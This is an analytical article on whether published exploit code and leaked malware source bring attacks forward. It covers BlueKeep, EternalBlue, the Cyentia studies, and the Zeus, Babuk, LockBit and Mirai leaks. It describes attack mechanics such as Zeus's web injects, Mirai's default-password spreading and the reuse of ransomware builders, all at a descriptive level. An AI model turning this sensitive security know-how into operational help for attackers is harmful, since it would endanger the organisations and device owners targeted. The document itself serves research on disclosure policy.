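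The module also helped defenders. Microsoft had a detection rule for it in early September, and weeks later that rule caught the attacks on Beaumont's honeypots. An effect on patching is harder to find. Kopriva (2019), in *Did the recent malicious BlueKeep campaign have any positive impact*, estimated the share of machines offering remote desktop connections that were vulnerable. That share had been falling more or less steadily for a couple of months, and news of the attacks did not speed up the decline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ignore BlueKeep's Damp Squib, People Must Patch Faster* reported that Beaumont still counted more than 724,000 exposed systems. A later count by Kopriva, reported in ITPro's *BlueKeep is still haunting thousands of enterprise systems*, found about 240,000.

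## Does publishing exploit code bring attacks forward?

BlueKeep was one flaw and the honeypot study followed one tool, but finding out whether publishing code usually brings attacks forward requires comparing many flaws. The best-known comparison is in two reports by the Cyentia Institute, a firm that analyses security data. Kenna Security, a company selling software that helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first, paid for the work and supplied most of the data.

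### The Cyentia and Kenna studies

*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020), by the Cyentia Institute, examined the more than 18,000 software flaws added in 2019 to the CVE list, the public register of known flaws. The institute found evidence of attacks on 473 of them by the middle of 2020. It used six sources, including two intrusion detection services and the security firm Fortinet, whose devices protect many company networks.

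They found that organisations, on average, fixed half of their vulnerable machines within about a month of the fix coming out. Attackers took about two and a half months to reach half of the organisations they would eventually attack. When exploit code came out before the fix, the whole spread of attacks ran an average of 47 days earlier than when the code came out after it, and organisations fixed the flaw somewhat later.

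These curves show percentages of very different totals. For three-quarters of the 473 flaws, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks, so half of a flaw's eventual victims could be a handful of companies or thousands.

*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) extended the comparison to the 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using data on fixes from nearly 500 organisations with 13 million machines. The gap between the two attack curves grew to 98 days. This is the average distance between the two whole curves, not the time between two first attacks, although the Cyentia Institute's summary page for Volume 7 describes it as attacks starting 98 days earlier. The curves move apart over time, and the researchers warned that a longer study would have produced a larger number.

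The second result was that, among flaws attackers had exploited, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine, activity was nearly 30 times as high when exploit code was public.

The 98 days come from comparing early publication with late publication, so they are evidence about when to publish exploit code, not whether to publish it. They do not fully support the claim by Kenna's chief technology officer, reported in Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, that the research "should remove any doubt" that the practice harms defenders. The researchers advised people who find flaws to allow more time between the fix and the exploit, and they praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws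 in other companies' software, for adding 30 days.

### Earlier attacks or earlier detection

*I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?*, by one of the institute's authors, offers a different reading of the 47 days. In 2010 he called researchers who revealed flaws at conferences "Narcissistic Vulnerability Pimps". He now allows that they might be helping, because security companies use public exploit code to write detection rules. Attacks might already have been happening, and the published code might only have let defenders see them sooner.

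An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Attackers target one company on day 0 and add another every 30 days until they have reached six. They attack each company every day after the first attempt. Sensors record none of these attacks until someone has written a detection rule, which is ready on day 10 if researchers publish exploit code early and on day 100 if they don't. The attackers behave the same way in both cases.

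| Company | First attack | First recorded attack, code published early | First recorded attack, code published late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 100 |
| 2 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 100 |
| 3 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 100 |
| 4 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 100 |
| 5 | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 6 | Day 150 | Day 150 | Day 150 |

The first recorded attack comes 90 days sooner with early publication, and the average over the six companies is 35 days sooner. Anyone looking only at the records would conclude that publishing the code had let attackers start earlier.

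In this example the gap closes over time because both rules exist after day 100, but in the Volume 7 data it widened. Earlier detection could therefore explain part of the gap in the first months, but probably not its continued growth.

The Cyentia researchers also tested the idea using the dates of detection rules. They reasoned that if attacks had been going on unseen, a burst of detections would immediately follow a new rule. For 17% of flaws, some organisation recorded an attack on the rule's first day, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all recorded attacks. This test is weak because steady, unseen attacks would cause only a jump from nothing to the usual level, not a burst. About 0.14% of steady attacks would fall on any one day of the two years that the researchers followed, so the low first-day share does not rule out earlier attacks.

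They also found that when exploit code preceded the fix, rules came out later relative to the flaw's entry in the CVE list. This is better evidence against the earlier-detection reading, which requires public code to speed up the rules. Newer work suggests that rule writers may still rely on published code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 45 flaws, 37 of which had a published rule for spotting attacks in system logs. For 33 of those, a proof of concept was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days. This order doesn't show that anyone used the code to write the rule, and defenders who relied on published rules typically had none for about three weeks after the code came out.

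Releasing exploit code early also did not seem to make organisations fix their machines faster. In Volume 7, they took an average of 63 days when the code came out before the fix and 53 days when it came out after. But these times start from the flaw's entry in the CVE list, and organisations cannot install a fix that does not exist yet, so part of the ten-day difference may be time spent waiting for the software's maker to release one.

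### Flaws that everybody wants

A simpler possible explanation for the 15-fold difference is that researchers and criminals are both drawn to serious flaws in widely used software. Attackers would probably have exploited many of the flaws with public code more heavily even if no code had been published. Cyentia's Volume 6 uses the same reasoning to explain why exploit code tends to appear around the day of the fix, attributing the timing to a "collective realization that a vulnerability is important" and not to the fix itself.

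The percentages for Volume 7 imply that attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and under 3% of the rest. Some of that difference must come from exploit writers and attackers choosing the same flaws. Some may also come from the sensors, which miss attacks that nobody has written a rule for.

Comparing the same flaws before and after publication would remove differences in popularity between flaws. *Prioritization to Prediction*, the first report in the series, found that detections jumped five-fold when exploit code came out. This suggests that publication increases attacks, though new detection rules released at the same time could also cause the jump. In Volume 6, organisations detected attacks on 21% of the flaws before anyone had published exploit code, so publication cannot have caused the first attacks on those flaws.

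### Three academic studies

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, avoided the detection problem by using the antivirus company Symantec's records of program files that consenting customers had downloaded, including files not yet known to be malicious. They took malware that Symantec had identified later and looked up when it first appeared on any of 11 million machines, so their dates did not depend on when somebody wrote a detection rule.

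Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Eleven of them had not previously been known as zero-days. Attacks are therefore sometimes already under way when a flaw is disclosed. But 15 of the 18 flaws had been used against fewer than 1,000 machines each, and after disclosure the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000-fold. Disclosure seems to have turned limited attacks into widespread ones. Bilge and Dumitras could not separate the effect of exploit code from that of the announcement or the fix, because these often come at about the same time. Their method also missed attacks through websites.

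In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared attacks on flaws that researchers had announced to everybody at once with attacks on flaws that researchers had first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same.

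The two researchers argued in LSE Business Review that attackers gave up earlier because defenders had put countermeasures in place earlier, so the results did not necessarily favour private reporting. This is a reasonable inference, but alerts count attempts rather than break-ins, and the same number of attempts does more damage if it comes while most machines are still unprotected. The researchers also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when many flaws became public at once and defenders were busy.

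The third study is the only one to include exploit code as a separate factor. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, recorded attacks on 14 honeypots for nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen flaws, 44 of which attracted attacks. They estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. That figure is too high because they entered one of the changes they averaged, a fall from 2.24 attacks a day to 0.28, as a rise. Correcting the sign lowers the average to about 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in their data. A regression that allowed for differences between flaws and periods gave 0.11.

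The variable for exploit code had no significant effect, but it could hardly have had one. The model already included a separate variable for almost every attacked flaw, which left the exploit variable very little to explain.

Arora and his colleagues found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a fix, and 16 days after a flaw became public with one. They concluded that fixes helped attackers build tools, as Litchfield had argued after Slammer. The averages rest on few flaws, and software makers may have hurried to fix the ones most likely to attract attacks.

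### EternalBlue

Microsoft issued a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. WannaCry began using it to spread on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data, followed on 27 June. It arrived in an update to Ukrainian accounting software and used EternalBlue as one of several ways to move through networks.

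Attackers had a month to study Microsoft's fix before EternalBlue leaked, and no worm appeared in that time. No BlueKeep worm appeared before the first public exploit or in the two months after it. Two cases prove little, particularly since EternalBlue worked far better than the first BlueKeep module, but they suggest that a reliable, ready-made exploit matters more than knowledge of the flaw.

Owners who had installed the March fix were safe from EternalBlue itself. The Cyentia researchers would have counted this as a case where the fix came first, which they consider better for defenders.

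The material that researchers published after the leak mattered less. Metasploit added its module to the weekly release only after WannaCry had struck, so the module cannot have helped the worm's authors. But on 27 April one of the module's two contributors had posted a recording of the network traffic that the leaked exploit produces, and a blogger writing as Krypt3ia later suggested a possible connection with WannaCry. Rapid7 reported that RiskSense, which employed the contributors, could not rule out that somebody had copied the recording. RiskSense argued that any recording of the exploit would have looked the same, and that the worm's authors had done much harder work themselves, including making their code operate DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same leak. It removed the recording after the blog post appeared. It said that, as far as it knew, WannaCry contained no code from the module,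 and it still believed that the benefits of working in public generally outweighed the risk. Both companies were defending their own work, but the order of events supports what they said about the module.

### How fast attackers move now

Attackers now often exploit a flaw before there is a fix. On average, the first attack came 63 days after the fix in 2018, 1 day before it in 2024 and an estimated 7 days before it in 2025, according to Mandiant figures reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

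A few very early attacks can pull this kind of average below zero even when most attacks come after the fix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers first use nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 100 days before it. The average is about minus 7 days. Zero-days are common enough for this to matter. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that they made up 97 of the 138 flaws that two analysts tracked for 2023.

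Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer emergency centre CIRCL, also checked where dates of first exploitation come from. They gathered open records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For 2,401 of these, the earliest date was only the day the flaw was added to a catalogue of exploited flaws, and catalogues sometimes add hundreds of old flaws in one day. One data collector had been recording the publication of exploit code as exploitation, and this error supplied 40% of the dates in their first measurement. Using those data to test whether published code leads to attacks would have made attacks appear to start as soon as the code was published.

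Other figures on speed need care too. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reported Rapid7's finding that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the US government's catalogue had fallen from 8.5 days to 5. That figure depends on how quickly the catalogue lists flaws as well as how quickly attackers exploit them. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, another tracker, the Zero Day Clock, puts the median time to exploit for 2018 at 771 days. Mandiant's average for the same year is 63 days, but the two use different samples and count from different events.

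The figures in Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) seem to contradict Mandiant's, but they mostly show how long attackers went on using one flaw in SonicWall firewalls. Sophos, a security company whose clients are mostly small, studied 661 break-ins from November 2024 to October 2025 and could confirm which flaw the attackers had used in 52 of them. The SonicWall flaw accounted for 35 of those 52. The median time from the publication of a proof of concept to its use against the victim was 296.5 days, and from the fix it was 322 days.

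Sophos and Mandiant also measure different things. Mandiant dates the first attack on each flaw anywhere in the world, while Sophos dates the attack on each of its clients. The first attack on a flaw can come before a fix exists, even if most victims are attacked many months later. Mandiant's three most exploited flaws of 2025 fit this pattern. For example, at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before there was a fix, and three more groups began using it afterwards.

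Publishing exploit code cannot bring forward attacks that began before the code was published. As more flaws are first attacked in secret, publication probably has less influence on when attacks begin and more on how many attackers join in. Publication can still draw attackers in quickly. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reported that honeypots recorded attacks on a flaw in a Fortinet product within six days of the exploit code's release.

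Disclosing more flaws need not lead to more attacks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. The number that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, mainly because fewer of the flaws were already under attack when the firms disclosed them. These disclosures came from the firms that make the software, and are much safer than a stranger publishing a working exploit before there is a fix.

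When PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws in the programming language in October 2026, site owners had at most five days to install the fixes before attackers had a working exploit. PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models, and the developers issued the emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported that month. Word had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites for fear that attackers using AI would be faster than the people installing the fixes, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

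## Zeus and leaked ransomware code: how new families were built

Unlike an exploit, most malware doesn't depend on a particular flaw, so its source code can stay useful for years if someone keeps updating it. A criminal who obtains the code gets a program that has already worked on victims' computers, and can rename it, add features or sell it as a kit. This can save even a well-staffed gang a great deal of work. Conti, a ransomware group with middle managers and a human resources department, struggled in early 2021 to get its program for one common kind of server to work, according to leaked chats described in SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware*.

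### Zeus before the leak

Zeus appeared around 2006 and stole from bank customers by changing what they saw in their web browsers. It could add boxes to a bank's login page that asked for a card number or PIN, and send the answers to the thief. It could also display a false balance to hide a transfer the thief had made. *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS* (Stone-Gross, 2012) explained that this was harder to spot than a fake website because the browser showed the bank's real address and the trick worked even on encrypted connections.

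The Zeus kit normally sold for as much as $10,000, according to The Register's *Source code leaked for pricey ZeuS crimeware kit* (2011). Its author used the nickname Slavik, and US prosecutors allege that he is a Russian named Evgeniy Bogachev. In 2010 a rival kit, SpyEye, was gaining customers, and Slavik announced that SpyEye's author would support Zeus from then on. Sandee, an investigator at the Dutch firm Fox-IT, wrote in *GameOver ZeuS* (2015), a history of the gang, that several variants then appeared, which suggested that more than one person had the source code.

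The Zeus source code was for sale before it leaked publicly. According to The Hacker News, CSIS, the firm that later found the leaked code, reported sellers on at least two criminal forums on 23 March 2011. By early May anyone could download it. The same happened in 2013 with Carberp, another banking malware kit. A forum member offered its source code to a single buyer on 5 June, and about three weeks later it was publicly available online, according to Krebs on Security (2013). A malware family that appears after a leak may therefore have been built from a private copy obtained before the leak.

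### GameOver Zeus and the kits that came from the leak

The first new kits appeared within a few months. By August 2011 criminals were selling Ice IX, which used the leaked code, for $1,800, according to eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild*. Citadel followed. Stone-Gross reported that both kits fixed bugs in the original Zeus and added features such as video recording and detection of sandboxes, the isolated systems in which researchers run malware to study it. The sellers had taken over maintaining the program for paying customers, which Slavik had given up.

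Somebody added parts of the leaked Zeus code to Ramnit, a worm that had been spreading since January 2010. KINS, a later kit based on Zeus, is also called ZeusVM, and its own builder leaked in 2015. Baker, Brumaghin and colleagues, of Cisco's security group Talos, found that Floki Bot's only major change to the leaked Zeus code was support for Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. No sample that criminals had actually used made use of Tor. Floki Bot's maker claimed that its traffic, unlike that of Zeus, would escape inspection, but the Talos researchers could intercept and decrypt it.

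GameOver Zeus, the most damaging Zeus family with an official loss figure, probably did not come from the leak. It appeared in September 2011, four months after the code became public, and Hutchings and Clayton list it among the kits that came from the leaked source, but Sandee traces it to Slavik himself. From 2009 Slavik worked closely with a gang that researchers named JabberZeus, and by the autumn of 2010 the gang had a private version of Zeus, numbered 2.1.0.X. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015), by investigators from Fox-IT, the security firm CrowdStrike and the FBI, distinguishes this private line from the leaked version, 2.0.8.9. The gang upgraded its private version to GameOver and moved some existing botnets over by sending them an update.

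Sandee's account is more convincing because it rests on version numbers and years of tracking the gang. Slavik also already had the source code, since he wrote the program, and the private version existed at least six months before the leak.

GameOver's main innovation was to remove the central server. Earlier botnets took orders from one server, which the police could seize. In GameOver, infected computers passed commands and stolen data to one another, so a court order that Microsoft obtained in March 2012 against other Zeus botnets had no effect on it. By 2014 it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, and the FBI put the losses at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. According to Secureworks' *Evolution of the GOLD EVERGREEN Threat Group*, banks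 lost about $100 million to GameOver's predecessor, JabberZeus, in 2009 alone, two years before anyone outside Slavik's circle could download the source.

The same gang ran CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program. The program was the gang's own and did not come from the leak. The Department of Justice cited an estimate of more than $27 million in ransoms in the first two months, while Sandee put the money paid to the operator at about $3 million.

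### Did the Zeus leak increase attacks on banks?

Several security firms predicted that free source code would lower prices, bring in new thieves and increase the number of attacks. In *Why Them?*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues tested this with Zeus configuration files that Fox-IT had captured between January 2009 and March 2013. Of these, 10,673 named websites to target. Each botnet encrypted its files with its own key, so the researchers counted keys to estimate the number of botnets.

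They found 1,334 botnets that were active only before May 2011, or about 48 a month, and 712 that were active only afterwards, or about 33 a month. The number of websites under attack averaged about 600 a month over the four years and did not rise after the leak.

The researchers suspected that the thieves were short of money mules rather than software. Mules receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and send it on for a commission. Stone-Gross noted that they usually have to live in the same country or area as the victim, and the gangs recruited them with spam offering work-from-home jobs. One bank had changed its defences on the assumption that mules were the thieves' most expensive resource. When it detected a fraudulent transfer, it followed the money until it could identify the mule, and only then stopped the attack. If mules are that scarce, cheaper malware would not necessarily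 lead to more theft.

The code that Zeus inserted into bank websites was also mostly recycled, both before and after the leak. Each piece appeared 27 times on average, and the code was more than 90% similar from one attack to the next. Thieves were therefore doing very little programming of their own even before the leak.

But the comparison probably leaves out much of what the leak produced. Only a small share of the files came from newer variants, many of which became active during 2012. The researchers had captured 144,625 suspected configuration files but could use just 7% of them. They excluded files that were corrupt, named no targets, or were in a format they could not read or decrypt. A developer who changed Zeus's encryption would have dropped out of the count. Some of the fall from 48 to 33 may therefore reflect thieves moving from plain Zeus to kits such as Citadel. Slavik had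 also stopped supporting Zeus in late 2010, which could have reduced its use even without a leak.

The study is good evidence against a surge in attacks with the original Zeus, but it offers little evidence about Citadel, which was important enough for Microsoft to obtain a court order against it in 2013. The leak also changed less for ordinary Zeus users than it seemed to, since they could already get pirated copies and free older versions. The source code was mostly valuable to people who wanted to make and sell a kit.

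The leaked Zeus code became less valuable over time. Sandee wrote in 2015 that Zeus variants had lost much of the market to kits whose makers still supplied updates. Leaked code saves its user the initial development, but someone still has to keep changing the program as antivirus companies learn to recognise it.

### Babuk and the move to Linux servers

The leak of Babuk, a ransomware family first reported in January 2021, had the clearest effect of any ransomware leak on what gangs could do. That September, one of its developers published its source code, including separate programs for Windows, network storage devices and ESXi. ESXi is VMware software that runs many virtual computers on one physical server, so a gang that encrypts the server's files can disable all the virtual computers at once. Ransomware developers had mostly written for Windows, and SentinelOne thinks far fewer of them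 knew how to write for ESXi and other Linux-related systems.

SentinelOne's researchers compiled the leaked code to use as a reference copy. They searched for other ransomware containing an ungrammatical message from Babuk's source, and compared how each program found and encrypted files. They identified ten families with ESXi programs derived from Babuk, which emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targets EXSi Devices* described another descendant, which its makers had modified for their own purposes.

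Uptake was slow at first. Until early 2022, SentinelOne saw little beyond a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and the occasional new Windows program, whereas variants of Mirai had multiplied within months. SentinelOne acknowledged that researchers focus mainly on Windows and can miss activity on Linux, so some variants may have existed before researchers noticed them.

Some of the gangs that used Babuk's code were already operating. Play had been attacking Windows computers, and the program SentinelOne found was its first known version for Linux. Ransom House at first claimed only to steal data, but later began encrypting files with Mario, a program with the same encryption functions as Babuk. Groups with fewer resources changed the code least. SentinelOne saw no obvious resemblance to Babuk in the ESXi programs of four large operations, ALPHV, Black Basta, Hive and LockBit.

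This fits the claim that publication gives more people the means to attack. The strong gangs had their own ESXi ransomware, and the leak let weaker ones attack ESXi too. It is harder to say how many more victims the leak produced. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers targeted virtualization systems such as ESXi in about 43% of the ransomware break-ins it handled in 2025, up from 29% in 2024, but gangs with their own ransomware also contributed to that rise.

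### What shared code can prove

Two programs can share code without one descending from the other, though analysts often infer descent from shared code. In February 2023, a campaign named ESXiArgs hit many cloud servers, and several reports said its ransomware came from Babuk. But SentinelOne found that the two had little in common except the same open-source encryption code, which anybody could have used.

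Dates can also rule out a public leak as the explanation for similar programs. SentinelOne found a program that resembled Babuk and used the same file extension as an ESXi program from REvil, another large gang. But REvil had been attacking with its ESXi program since June 2021, three months before the Babuk leak. SentinelOne suggested that the gangs might have hired the same outside developer or that there might have been smaller private leaks, but it reached no conclusion about the connection to REvil.

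The evidence is stronger for Conti. Its working ESXi program appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak and about a year after its members complained in chats about their own attempts at one. An earlier test version, which SentinelOne thinks is its predecessor, has a file-searching function remarkably similar to Babuk's. Conti may therefore have solved its problem with a rival's leaked code, though it might have got the code privately.

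Somebody then leaked Conti's own Windows source code in 2022, and it is likewise unclear whether that code was the basis for the ransomware of Akira, one of the most active groups of 2025. Akira was the most common ransomware brand in Sophos's (2026) cases, at 22.58%. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) ranks Akira's ransomware, which Mandiant calls REDBIKE, as the second most frequent malware family in its 2025 investigations. Google's group found REDBIKE in 30% of the ransomware incidents it analysed, but those incidents also came mainly from Mandiant's cases, so the figure isn't independent confirmation.

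Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) mentions some overlap between Akira's code and Conti's. If Akira was built from the leaked code, it would be the most successful ransomware family known to have started that way. But Conti broke up the same year its code leaked, and a former member could have brought the code to Akira, just as Slavik used his own private version of Zeus for GameOver. Akira would contain the same functions in either case, so telling the two origins apart would take other evidence, such as code in Akira that existed in Conti's private versions but not in the leaked one.

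Even if Akira's developers started from the leaked files, that would not show that the leak caused Akira's attacks. People able to run a large ransomware operation could probably have bought or written another encryption program, perhaps a few months later.

### The LockBit builder

LockBit was already a large ransomware business when its builder leaked. The group rented its software to affiliates, who carried out the break-ins and kept up to 80% of each ransom. In September 2022 a developer associated with the group leaked the builder for LockBit 3.0, according to Trend Micro's *LockBit Attempts to Stay Afloat With a New Version*. The builder let users write their own ransom notes.

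Almost immediately after the leak, the security firm Kaspersky responded to a break-in by someone using the LockBit builder under the name National Hazard Agency. The ransom note demanded a specific sum and gave an email address and a messaging account, whereas LockBit sent victims to its own negotiation site. Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* analysed 396 LockBit samples. Of these, 312 came from the leaked builders, according to Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*, and the ransom notes in 77 did not mention LockBit.

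Those 77 samples, about a fifth of the total, are the best sign that outsiders used the builder, but they can't be used to count gangs. One gang can make many samples, and an outsider can keep the LockBit name because victims have heard of it. Most of the samples used the builder's default settings with few changes, which Kaspersky took to mean that the attackers were in a hurry or lazy.

A builder is easy to use, but its user still has to break into a network. Kaspersky's *Using the LockBit builder to generate targeted ransomware* describes a later attack in which the intruder obtained an administrator's password and then generated a version of the ransomware for that network. Producing the program was probably easier than getting the password, which already gave the attacker control of much of the network.

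### Flaws that came with the code

Ransomware works only if victims cannot decrypt their files without paying, and a mistake in the encryption can let them do so. A criminal who copies the code also copies its mistakes. LockBit paid outsiders up to $50,000 for reporting such flaws. People using the leaked builder did not have the source code, so they could not easily fix these flaws. The security company Calif found an encryption bug in ransomware that an attacker had made with the builder.

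The Turkish programmer Utku Sen published the source code of the Hidden Tear ransomware in August 2015 as a teaching sample, and criminals used it in real attacks. Sen later said he had deliberately left a weakness in the encryption, and researchers were able to write free recovery tools for some variants. The protection was limited, since anyone who understood the weakness could fix it in the public code and release the corrected version.

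A leak can also help victims of the original gang. SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware* reported that researchers used the Babuk leak to produce a free decryption tool about two months after it happened. The tool's existence doesn't show that Babuk's encryption was faulty, because a leak may include the gang's keys as well as its code. A tool that relies on keys helps only the victims those keys belong to, not people attacked later by someone else using the same software.

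### New attacks or new names

How much an attacker gained from the leaked LockBit builder depended on whether an established group would work with them. An existing LockBit affiliate could use it to keep the fifth or more of each ransom that normally went to the group, but lost the group's negotiation site and help. That affiliate would probably have attacked the same companies anyway. Someone no established group would accept gained much more, and any attacks by these people are the most likely to have happened only because of the leak. A ransom note rarely shows which kind of attacker wrote it.

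The number of ransomware brands is a poor guide to the amount of ransomware activity, because a leaked builder lets a group start a new brand with very little work. Sophos counted 51 brands in its latest cases, 24 of them new. GuidePoint Security's *Q1 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) reports that the leading names changed between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, while the total number of claimed victims stayed about level. Victims claimed by Qilin fell from 484 to 361 and those claimed by Akira from 226 to 176, while those claimed by a group named The Gentlemen rose from 35 to 182. These figures are the gangs' own claims. They show that one brand can grow quickly without a matching rise in the total, but not that the same people moved from one group to another.

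Attackers can sometimes do without ransomware code. Sophos found that only four ransomware brands or techniques had appeared in its cases every year since 2020: the families LockBit, MedusaLocker and Phobos, and the misuse of BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. An attacker who already controls a company's Windows computers can lock them with BitLocker, so a leaked encryption program for Windows removes a fairly small obstacle. ESXi servers don't run Windows, which is one reason Babuk's code was more useful to a weak gang than another Windows program would have been.

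## Mirai: ten years of botnets from published code

Ransomware gangs can hide how many victims they have, but researchers can count the machines in a botnet from outside if those machines search the internet for new victims, as Mirai's did. Researchers had recordings of these searches from before, during and after the release of Mirai's source code in September 2016, and few other leaks of malware code left such good data.

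### What Mirai did and who wrote it

Mirai infected household devices, mainly routers, security cameras and video recorders. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses. When it found another device that accepted remote logins, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. If one worked, a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. Restarting a device removed the infection, but the device could soon be reinfected if its password stayed the same.

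The infected devices then waited for commands to join distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it can no longer serve its real users.

Paras Jha and Josiah White had founded ProTraf Solutions, which sold protection against denial-of-service attacks to people running Minecraft servers. According to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 history by the internet-scanning company Censys, ProTraf launched attacks itself and then offered to stop them. It also rented out attack time. Jha and White brought in Dalton Norman to help build the botnet that became Mirai.

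In September 2016 they attacked OVH, a large French hosting company, and then the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who reported on people selling DDoS attacks. The attack on Krebs reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on his site since 2012. Akamai stopped protecting the site, and Krebs had to move it to a Google service.

Nine days after that attack peaked, Jha posted the source code under the name Anna-senpai. He announced in the post that he was retiring, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. He may also have wanted to hide his group's involvement. While only his group had the code, every Mirai attack pointed to them, and Bursztein notes that the release made it much harder to tell who was behind an attack. Krebs still named Jha as the probable author in January 2017.

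### How researchers counted the devices

Bursztein worked with Antonakakis and others on the 2017 measurement study. Their main source was a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that receives stray traffic, including probes from malware scanning for devices to infect. They had its records from 18 July 2016, two weeks before Mirai appeared, to 28 February 2017.

Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because each carried its destination address in a field that other software normally fills with a random number. Antonakakis and colleagues expected about 86 of the telescope's 370 billion packets to match this pattern by chance, but found 116 billion. The matching packets came from 55 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices, because home devices often change address. The researchers therefore counted the devices that were scanning at the start of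 each hour.

Mirai started from a single address on 1 August and infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. In September the number of infected devices varied between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to roughly 100,000 by the end of February.

To tell the variants apart, the researchers collected 1,028 Mirai programs from honeypots and from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. They extracted the password lists and the names of the control servers, then searched internet address records for other names that had used the same machines. This produced 33 groups of control servers, and no two groups shared a machine. Fewer than 33 operators probably ran them, since some groups attacked the same unusual targets.

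### Before and after the release

Mirai was already changing before the release. Its creators added passwords, made the program delete its own file after starting, and had it shut down rival malware on the same device. After the release, many people changed the code at once, and the researchers found 48 new sets of passwords between November and February.

The three largest botnets differed widely in how much their operators had changed the code. The sizes below are the highest daily number of lookups of each botnet's control servers by customers of a large US internet provider. They are only a rough guide because most infected devices were in other countries, especially Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam.

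| Botnet | Most lookups in a day | Changes to the code | Best-known targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn botnet | 61,440 | No sign of development in the programs collected | Dyn, gaming services |
| Original botnet | 58,335 | Its authors' own updates before the release | Krebs on Security, OVH |
| Lonestar botnet | 36,378 | New ways in, new methods of finding its control servers | Lonestar Cell |

Dyn ran part of the system that translates website names into internet addresses. When a botnet flooded it on 21 October, three weeks after the release, many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. The same botnet was attacking PlayStation's servers and other gaming services, so the researchers think the attacker was targeting gamers and disrupted the other sites by accident. Nobody has publicly identified the operator, who needed few changes, if any, to the published code to build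 the largest botnet in the table. Another group kept adding passwords, but its botnet ranked only 19th of 33.

The attacks on Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, began ten days later and numbered 616, the most against any victim in the study. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, admitted that a rival provider had paid him $10,000 to attack the company. Kaye had also added the router exploit that caused the Deutsche Telekom outage. He had wanted to infect the routers quietly, but his program was faulty and knocked 900,000 of them offline. He was already selling hacking services before Mirai, so he would probably have found another way to do this kind of work without the code.

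The release created more botnets, but at first it did not increase the number of infected devices, which stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for almost two months while rival operators competed for the same cameras and routers. Operators also attacked each other, and 47 of the 484 control server addresses that Akamai saw were targets of Mirai attacks. The number of infected devices rose to 600,000 only when Kaye's exploit let Mirai infect routers that password guessing could not reach. The increase was brief because Deutsche Telekom was able to update its customers' routers remotely and soon did so.

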